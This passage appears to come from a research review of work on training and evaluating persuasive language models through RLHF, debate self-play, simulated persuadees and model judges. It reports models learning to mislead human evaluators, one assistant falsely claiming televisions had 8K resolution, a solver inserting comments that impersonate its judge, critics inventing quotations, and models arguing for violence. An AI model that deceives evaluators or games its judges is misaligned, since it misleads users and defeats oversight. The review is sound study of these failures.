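A persuader trained on one judge may learn only what works on that judge, so researchers can test it on judges that were not used in training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model trained to persuade a larger one also became better at persuading models from the Mistral and Qwen families. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward was the change in a simulated persuadee's belief after each turn, and the persuader also persuaded models that were not used in training.

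El and Zou also tested one of their models on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained on the simulated audience's choices and thoughts, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to its win rate with the simulated audience, so the changes made by training also appealed to people.

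These results show that the persuaders did not rely entirely on the quirks of one judge, but they may still have exploited biases that many judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. In the example with 16 replies, suppose half the variance in bias is specific to the rater and half is shared by all raters. The chosen reply then gains 0.8 points from quality, 1.6 from shared bias and 1.6 from the rater's own bias. A new judge would have the shared bias but not the original rater's own, and so would score the reply 2.4 points above average. That is 60 per cent of the 4-point gain with the original rater, although quality accounts for only a fifth of those 4 points.

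New judges would be more useful if they also had better information. El and Zou's participants could have known that a pitch was false only if they already knew the product. Researchers could give a second group the manufacturer's description and measure how much of the trained model's lead remained.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The passages came from the collection that Khan and colleagues had used for their debates. For this training they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of answers to these questions and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They also trained a small DeepSeek model to write programs, rewarding it for programs that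 passed two simple tests similar to their human evaluators' checks.

They then asked 35 people to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs produced before and after training. The evaluators could consult the passage or run the program but had only 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs approved before and after |
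|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of answers to these questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were barely more correct after training. With the first reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance at judging the trained model's answers. They spent about as long on each output as before, or slightly longer, so they had not become careless.

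The first two rows are good evidence that the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. About half the answers were correct, so if the evaluators had only become more likely to approve any answer, fewer mistakes on right answers would have offset the extra mistakes on wrong ones. The result for programs is less clear because most of the programs were wrong, so approving more of everything would by itself have raised the error rate.

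Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result and found that the training was far from ordinary, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the passage that a question was about, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the language model did not have enough information to find the answer, though it could still learn to argue more convincingly.

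Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences between chatbots. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passages therefore accounted for most of the gain. In terms of the earlier example, the score could depend much more on quality when the models had the full passages.

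The new experiment covered only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The original study shows that training can produce a model that exploits human evaluators, because real people approved more wrong answers and made more errors. The study is poor evidence that training does this when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on feedback from their users have already misled people. They question how often this happens when developers train on feedback from hired raters.

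Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than with the other rewards. But because the reward depended only on the answer, the Llama model's explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. A developer who also wants good explanations has to reward them, which reintroduces the judge's biases.

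On questions without a known answer, a developer could subtract points for each false claim instead. This should discourage claims like the invented survey in Ruth's conversation, but it would not penalize leaving out the two towns. An automated fact-checker is also another judge, and a model trained against it may learn to make false claims that the checker tends to miss.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

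People can often judge advice better after they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier and later ratings of a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the price and features of three products, while the customer could learn the features only by asking. A larger Llama model played the customer, who bought one product or none and rated the assistant from 1 to 5.

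The researchers also scored how well the purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable television cost £400 would score 0.8.

When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while the customers' benefit fell, eventually below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had that resolution, when none did.

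Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer find out whether the product met her needs before she rated the assistant. A language model simulated this outcome without seeing what the assistant had said, so the assistant could not improve it by exaggerating. Ratings and actual benefit now rose together. In the example with the 8K television, the assistant trained this way said that none of the products qualified. The researchers also report that human participants in an online study made better choices with this version and were more satisfied with it.

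This comparison is better evidence of exploitation than a fall in accuracy during training, because the researchers changed what the judge knew. Exaggeration earned the assistant higher ratings until the judge could discover the truth. However, the judges during training were simulated, and real shoppers might be more suspicious or check the product's specifications elsewhere.

Delayed ratings work in this case because the customer will find out whether her television has 8K resolution. But Ruth may never find out whether a lower speed limit prevented injuries in her town, since a change of a few injuries a year could easily be due to chance. If researchers asked her again after six months, they would learn whether she still agreed with the model, but she might be no better able to judge its argument than on the first day.

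*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for a persuader that asks simulated people for donations. The reward counts their stated willingness to donate and the amount they give, and subtracts points if they later change their minds. The penalty should discourage pressure that people soon regret, but it is unlikely to stop the persuader from citing an invented survey if nobody corrects it.

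## Self-play as a way to build and test persuaders

In self-play, a persuader debates a copy of itself that argues for the opposite answer and gains by exposing false evidence, such as an invented survey. The method has worked very well in chess and Go, where the rules decide who won. In a debate a judge decides, so a model can win more often either by arguing better or by learning what the judge gets wrong.

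### How a model learns from debating itself

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. An attempt at Anthropic the year before had shown no significant gain. The 2024 study used the same collection of stories as the earlier debate experiments, and again the debaters could read the story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

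The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Without further training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. The probabilities it gave were also overconfident. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

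The debater first learned by imitating transcripts of human debaters and GPT-4, which gave it a passable style but did not train it to win.

Then the model debated copies of itself. Whenever the side being trained had to speak, the researchers had it write two speeches and continued the debate from each. The trained side spoke twice, so this produced four finished debates. Suppose the judge's confidence in the trained side is 0.80 and 0.60 in the two debates that follow opening A, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the two that follow opening B. Opening A gets a reward of 0.70, the judge's average confidence across its two debates, and opening B gets 0.50. Each set of four debates provides three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings, and the two second speeches after each opening. The reward does not depend on which answer to the question is correct.

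The model learned from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely without training a separate reward model. It starts from how far training has shifted the model towards speech A and away from speech B:

*d* = log(*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)) − log(*π*(B) / *π*₀(B))

Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a speech, and *π*₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. The method converts *d* into an implied probability of preferring A:

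*Q* = σ(*βd*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Before training, *d* is 0 and *Q* is 0.5. If A becomes twice as likely as it was and B half as likely, *d* is 1.39. With *β* set to 0.5, as in this experiment, *Q* is then 0.67. When A is the preferred speech, ordinary DPO minimises

loss = −log *Q*

This loss keeps falling as *d* grows, whether the judge preferred A by a wide margin or by a hair. Arnesen and colleagues knew the margin, so they used the two rewards to set a target:

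*P* = σ(*γ*(*r*_A − *r*_B))

loss = −*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*)

For debate they set *γ* to 7. Rewards of 0.70 and 0.50 give a target of 0.80, and the loss is lowest when *Q* reaches it. At that point A has become about 16 times more likely relative to B than it was before. With rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 the target is only 0.53, and the loss is lowest after a relative increase of about a third. They also added a small term meant to keep the better speech probable in absolute terms. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which taken literally would do the opposite, so it is probably a misprint.)

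Finally, the improved model debated itself again on 1,252 questions, which produced another 7,512 pairs. The researchers then retrained the imitation-trained model on the old and new pairs together. They did this for two rounds.

### A much better debater and a slightly better judge

The fully trained model beat the imitation-trained one in 82.5 per cent of their debates. The win rate against an average opponent from different stages of training rose from 31 to 67 per cent. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the imitation-trained model did the same, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

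The Elo formula puts these two gains on one scale, where the rise in win rate is worth about 260 points. Debate judges were right 77 per cent of the time on average during training. If their accuracy rose from 75 to 79 per cent, the truth advantage grew from about 190 points to 230, and the model became roughly 280 points better at defending right answers and 240 points better at defending wrong ones. The training would then have favoured the truth, but most of what the model learned would help it defend right and wrong answers alike.

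Consultants trained in the same way, but without an opponent, lacked even that small advantage. The judge sided with them 36 per cent of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but became no more accurate. Their arguments also got worse. By the end of training, 98 per cent of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech repeated quotations from its first. Consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer words than at the start, while debaters quoted 96 per cent more. The consultants' drop varied so much that it was barely statistically significant.

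Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judge the same models. Across the stages of training, the correlation between its win rates and the original judge's was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tactics that worked mainly on the judge used in training. The debaters' result is encouraging, but GPT-4o and the original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, come from the same company and may well share weaknesses.

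It is less clear that the debaters improved because they refuted each other. The researchers compared debate with several ways of presenting consultants to the judge:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, assessed separately | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The consultants in the third row never saw each other's speeches, yet they gave the judge most of the benefit of debate. The judge was also as accurate in debates with only an opening speech as in debates with two speeches. So the judge seems to have gained mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent may still matter during training, because a speech with no evidence looks worse beside one that quotes the story.

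### When a trick pays

The argument for self-play is that a trick keeps working only if the opponent cannot expose it. This applies the original argument for debate to training, and it depends on the judge as much as on the opponent.

Suppose that a debater can either argue honestly, which includes pointing out the other side's tricks, or exploit the judge with claims it has made up. The table gives invented chances that the first debater wins:

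| First debater | Second debater | Judge ignores rebuttals | Judge checks rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50% | 50% |
| Honest | Exploiting | 30% | 70% |
| Exploiting | Honest | 70% | 30% |
| Exploiting | Exploiting | 50% | 50% |

If the judge ignores rebuttals, exploiting the judge raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, whatever the opponent does. If the judge checks rebuttals, honesty raises it by 20 points. Training should therefore lead both copies of the model to exploit the first judge and be honest with the second.

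Real judges fall somewhere in between. If the opponent spots a trick and convinces the judge of it with probability *q*, an exploiting debater beats an honest one 70 − 40*q* per cent of the time, which is more than half whenever *q* is below one half. Even with a fairly good opponent who spots 80 per cent of tricks and a fairly good judge who accepts 60 per cent of correct rebuttals, only 48 per cent of tricks are exposed, and the exploiting debater wins about 51 per cent of the time.

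The win rate can't show whether self-play training has made a debater more misleading, because two copies of the same debater each win half their debates either way. If both copies start padding their speeches with "absolutely", neither gains an advantage over the other, but a person who later hears only one of them may be easier to mislead.

Comparing a model with its earlier versions only partly avoids this problem. A model can win 82.5 per cent of its debates against a poor debater without being a good debater itself. Debating styles can also cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so that each version learns to beat the previous one but the fourth debates the same way as the first.

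The judge must also check rebuttals, because if it takes them on trust, the easiest way to win is to accuse an honest opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with untrained debaters on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to verify. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no benefit, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same study.

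### Stronger models and a critic that bluffs

The 2024 experiment used a small model and questions that quotations from a story could settle. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hard mathematics problems. As solver, the model wrote a solution, and as critic, the same model argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model that did not change during training then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

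For comparison, they trained a solver on the same judge's votes without a critic. The solver soon learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell.

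With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a solver rewarded directly for correct answers. The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two solvers. That estimate is less certain than it looks, because the 77.3 comes from a single training run and the statistics treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because developers whose questions have no known answers cannot see when a model starts to get worse and training should stop.

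However, the critic did not become honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. Although the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it did so often at first but rarely by the end, because it earned nothing by agreeing.

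They also made the judge weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, although the solver began to write in capital letters and make accusations.

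So the solver can improve while the critic learns to bluff. Kenton and colleagues describe another recent project with this pattern, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic swayed the judge with spurious objections. That may be acceptable to someone who wants only the solutions, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the critic as a persuader or treat its win rate as a measure of good argument. In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded for recognising wrong solutions learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, so knowing the right answer evidently did not make this judge easy to persuade.

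To check for cycles, the researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Later solvers beat earlier ones until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and critics improved for about the first quarter. After that, neither clearly improved, and no cycles appeared.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated self-play without changing any model's weights. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which ones the solver and critic would have chosen at different levels of selectivity. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, but choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. By contrast,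 Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

The two results may differ because choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions is much weaker optimization than training. A fixed critic may catch most of the tricks in a small sample but miss those a solver would discover over thousands of attempts. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about its own result, which is also based on only 28 questions. I expect the trained critic to matter more as training goes on, but neither study settles this.

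In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the rules of prover–estimator debate, which aim to defeat arguments too long to check. The two players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou see a general mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find. But their models had only 1 billion parameters and may simply have been unable to break an argument into sensible steps.

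### Learning to predict the persuadee

The opponent can also be the one the model is trying to convince. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained 3-billion-parameter persuaders to change the views of a simulated persuadee that began each conversation opposed to the claim. This is not self-play, because the persuadee model stayed the same throughout training.

Before each message, the persuader listed three objections the persuadee might have. A separate classifier then predicted from the conversation how strongly the persuadee held each one, and the persuader could use these predictions to decide what to say. Its reward was the change in the persuadee's agreement, divided by the room left for change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gave a reward of 0.5, because agreement rose by 0.3 out of a possible 0.6.

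Language models sometimes agree with both a statement and its opposite. Han and colleagues therefore asked the persuadee about both and scored the difference, so a persuadee that agreed equally with both would score 0.5 and not look convinced.

These are the average changes in agreement, in points out of 100, over three sets of topics. Only Qwen 2.5 served as persuadee during training:

| Persuader | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
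|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, trained on reward alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, with predicted objections | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, trained on reward alone | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, with predicted objections | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

The Llama persuader's training carried over well to the two new persuadees, but the Qwen persuader's did not. After training on reward alone, the Qwen persuader was worse at persuading Phi-4 than it had been before any training, and training with predicted objections only brought it back to its untrained level. An average over the three persuadees would hide this, because on average all the trained versions do better than the untrained ones.

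The predictions of what the persuadee thought seem to be the useful part. A Qwen persuader that listed objections without these predictions moved its training persuadee by 11.9 points, less than the one trained on reward alone did. A persuader given the persuadee's true attitudes instead of predictions moved it by 19.4 points, almost the same as with the classifier's predictions.

According to GPT-4o's labels, the trained persuader conceded points, looked for common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the original, and relied less on rhetoric. These changes sound like better argument, but all the topics were controversial and the study did not measure a truth advantage. A persuader that can identify the weakest objection can answer it honestly or with a fabrication. Plain training on reward made the persuader repeat itself, as it did with Arnesen and colleagues' consultants.

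In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, a few players hide their role and everyone votes on whom to expel. The judges are also players, so they can learn to resist tricks that would keep working on a frozen judge. The rules also make it possible to tell afterwards who was lying. But the hidden players win by deceiving the rest, so self-play rewards lying as directly as it rewards catching liars. A researcher would need to report win rates for the two roles separately to show which had improved.

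### A test that self-play cannot pass by accident

Researchers should test a model trained by self-play against a few fixed debaters set aside before training, including some built by other people. A rising win rate against them cannot come from a trick that both copies of the model have adopted, or from cycling through strategies without improving overall. Skilled humans would be especially useful opponents, such as the debaters who practised against a model in the comparison with human experts. Researchers should also test the model arguing alone, since most persuaders outside a laboratory have no opponent.

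A persuader should argue for both right and wrong answers against the same opponents, so that researchers can tell whether its advantage when arguing for right answers has grown or it has only become more persuasive.

The judges should not have been used in training, and some of them should be people. New model judges alone are a weak safeguard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that earned high scores from their training judge by producing outputs built to fool it. The same outputs also did well with a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that relies on a model judge. Model judges can also miss effects that occur in people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models.

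Few of these results have been checked on people in this way. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, but used models to judge the trained debaters. Models also judged the mathematics and programming problems. Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and guess the persuadee's final attitude, and the guesses matched the model's own answer 78 per cent of the time. This shows that people could tell what the simulated persuadee thought, not that the same messages would have persuaded them. El and Zou's sales pitches did persuade human readers, but the training involved no debate.

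Such a test would be expensive with human judges. Researchers would need about 1,730 independent verdicts on each version of the debater to detect a rise in accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent with 80 per cent power. The largest persuasion experiments could collect that many, but it is many times what most debate studies have collected.

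## Tests that replace human judges with models

Detecting a small improvement in a debater can take well over a thousand human verdicts, so many researchers use a second model as the judge. Hackenburg and colleagues needed seven months to collect the conversations for their comparison of models with human experts. Kowal and colleagues report that their Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests how often models try to persuade, covers 600 topics in about 10 minutes.

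Some topics are also too dangerous to test on people. Researchers could not responsibly show volunteers a model's best case for joining a terrorist group, because a few might be convinced. Even experiments on milder topics have drawn serious ethical objections, as when researchers secretly tested persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum.

### One model persuades another

The most direct substitute for a human judge is a simulated persuadee, a model that plays a person whose opinion might change. In an early example, *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote arguments about climate change and another reported whether they had changed its opinion. Human judges then assessed the arguments too. The arguments that did best with both people and models offered knowledge, signalled trust, expressed support or conveyed status, though people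 markedly preferred knowledge.

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) extended this to multi-turn conversations. One model tries to persuade another, which states its position before and after, and the score is how far that position moved. Each model can take either role, so the test also measures how easily a model is persuaded. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both did 30 per cent better than Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3.

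A persuader's score therefore depends on which model plays the persuadee. Switching persuadees affects some persuaders' scores differently from others', so it can also change how persuaders compare. In Han and colleagues' experiment, training improved one persuader's results with two simulated persuadees and worsened them with a third. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) likewise reports that the choice of simulated persuadee changed the ranking of leading models. An ordinary language model in that role responded too readily to a crude persuader. The paper's alternative, which tracks the persuadee's beliefs in an explicit network of probabilities, scored 81.3 for human likeness against the ordinary model's 64.7, though a language model judged the likeness.

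### A score from a model's answer probabilities

A simulated persuadee may become less sure of its view without changing its answer. To capture this, Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, compares how likely the persuadee is to give each possible answer before and after hearing an argument. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the set of probabilities before the argument, *Q* the set after it, and *M* the average of the two, the standard formula is

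JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

It runs from 0, when nothing has changed, to 1, when the two sets have no answer in common.

Suppose a model playing Ruth supports the lower speed limit with probability 0.2 before the argument and 0.6 after it. The averages are 0.4 for support and 0.6 for opposition, so

first sum = 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.13

second sum = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.12

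JSD ≈ ½ × (0.13 + 0.12) ≈ 0.12

The divergence does not show which way the persuadee moved, so anyone who uses it has to check the direction separately. If the argument had lowered the model's support from 0.6 to 0.2, the score would also be 0.12. The divergence also gives different scores to shifts of the same size. A rise from 0 to 0.4 scores 0.24, twice as much as the rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A persuader can therefore look better simply because its persuadees started out more certain.

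The larger assumption is that a model's answer probabilities resemble human beliefs. Roy would have preferred to use human sceptics but lacked the time and money, and assumes that models trained on human writing are reasonable substitutes.

### Judging only whether a model tried

The Attempt to Persuade Eval largely avoids this assumption because its judge model records only whether the persuader tried, not whether it succeeded. GPT-4o plays the persuadee, which starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A separate check identifies refusals.

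Every model Kowal and colleagues tested tried to persuade on harmless facts and opinions, but the models differed on clearly harmful subjects. GPT-4o argued for physical violence in 83 per cent of cases and refused in 16 per cent. It argued for mass murder in 48 per cent and refused in 38 per cent. After the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards, it argued for physical violence in 100 per cent of cases and for mass murder in 93 per cent. The unmodified GPT-4o refused all requests for direct help with 100 harmful acts, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit 59 of them.

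A developer can act on results like these quickly. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, report that they told Google about the most extreme cases, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for them. The improvement did not last. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models on the clearly harmful subjects:

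| Model | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |

Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that described the conversation as research, lowered one rate for Gemini 3 Pro to 75 per cent. So the percentage depends on the settings and wording, but neither explains why Gemini 3 Pro differs from the other two companies' models.

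To check the judge model, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The model's labels matched their majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. This probably understates its accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and included as many unusual cases as possible. The choice of judge model made little difference. Using the same conversations, five models gave estimates of between 56 and 65 per cent for GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on harmful subjects.

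Model judges are much worse at telling how hard a persuader is trying than at detecting whether it is trying at all. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade with a given intensity and asked the judge to identify that intensity. The judge was right 86 per cent of the time when it only had to tell an attempt from no attempt, but 2 per cent of the time on a 100-level scale, where random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The low score may be partly due to the persuader, since probably no writer could make level 62 differ from level 63.

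Other tests still use grades. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a model rates persuasion from 1 to 5 and gives a 3 to a persuader that offers reasoned arguments, responds to concerns and shows flexibility. This grade measures whether a message looks persuasive to a model, and a persuader could earn it without changing anybody's opinion.

### Models and people reading the same arguments

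On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. These marks allow an unusually direct check on simulated persuadees. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 2,262 posts to form 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the role of the poster, judging one reply at a time on whether it had changed "their" view.

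Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so a model that guessed would agree with the posters 50 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement rises above chance:

κ = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 58.9 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.178). The worst, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them 54 per cent of the time (0.079). The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a panel of models would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

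Low agreement does not prove that models respond to arguments differently from people. The only information the models had about the posters was what the posters had written, and a human stranger might also struggle to predict which reply would convince them. Some replies marked as failures may also have begun an exchange that later persuaded the poster.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test with the models predicting the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. The models' error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80 per cent of replies persuasive when it played the poster and about 20 per cent when it observed. The replies were the same both times, and half of them had persuaded the real poster. The model was about equally inaccurate in both roles. A researcher who used it could report that an argument usually succeeds or usually fails,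 depending on which role the prompt gave the model.

The study also compared what makes a reply succeed with people and with models. In this table, a number above 1 means that the feature went with more success:

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that do not appear in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
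| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists or similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People and models differed most clearly on novelty. People were more often convinced by replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Assertive words helped persuade people but had no detectable effect on models. Formatting had almost the same measured effect on both, although Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive to it. The effect was statistically significant for models and just missed significance for people, which is not evidence that the two differ.

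These differences could mislead someone trying to detect exploitation. A model judge may not react to an assertive tone or an emotional appeal where a person would. Purely emotional replies convinced 42 per cent of posters but only 24 per cent of the models, on average. The comparison covers only about 60 replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Simulating 391 real people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave models much more information about each person. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, rated their opinion again on a five-step scale and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's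 demographic details, personality scores and first opinion.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in their average predictions, though errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 steps, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 steps on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, was off by 0.64 steps, which is 16 points on a 0–100 scale and more than the whole persuasive effect in most experiments with people.

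Simulated people also made small changes to their opinions more often than real people, who usually kept theirs but moved further when they did change. A persuader that slightly shifts every simulated person's opinion may therefore fail to change most real people's. The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to those of the people they were imitating. Each model tended to rank the comments the same way whoever it was imitating, although real people disagreed with one another.

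Wording affected the simulated results here too. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, which made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 steps with one wording and 0.05 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.36 among the human participants.

The models' accuracy depended on whether they were given a person's first opinion. When they had to guess it from the person's demographics and personality, all six got the distribution of opinions wrong, with too few people at the extremes, and their later predictions were significantly biased too. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. This counts against Roy's assumption that a persona is enough to produce human-like beliefs. It also suggests that simulations could be improved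 inexpensively by surveying real people once and using their answers as the starting point.

### A judge that follows rules of argument

Human judges can be exploited, which is one reason to want a judge unlike them. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish arguing well from sounding persuasive. They held 192 debates on British politics among 13 computer science students and nine set-ups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Software based on a formal theory of argument tracked each side's claims, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

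The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in the human ranking. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. The set-up that people found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o that could look up material and divide the work among several copies, came thirteenth under those rules. The two rankings put the same debater ahead in 62 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from unrelated rankings.

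Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetorical polish and sound argument. Their formal ranking is weak evidence for that, because each model decided whether it had itself conceded. A model that never conceded would never lose, however bad its arguments, and models trained to please their users could well give up strong positions too readily. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest using a neutral adjudicator. They also report no measure of uncertainty for the rankings, and some students met only a few opponents. A model can probably sound better than its arguments are, but this experiment can't measure the difference.

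### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

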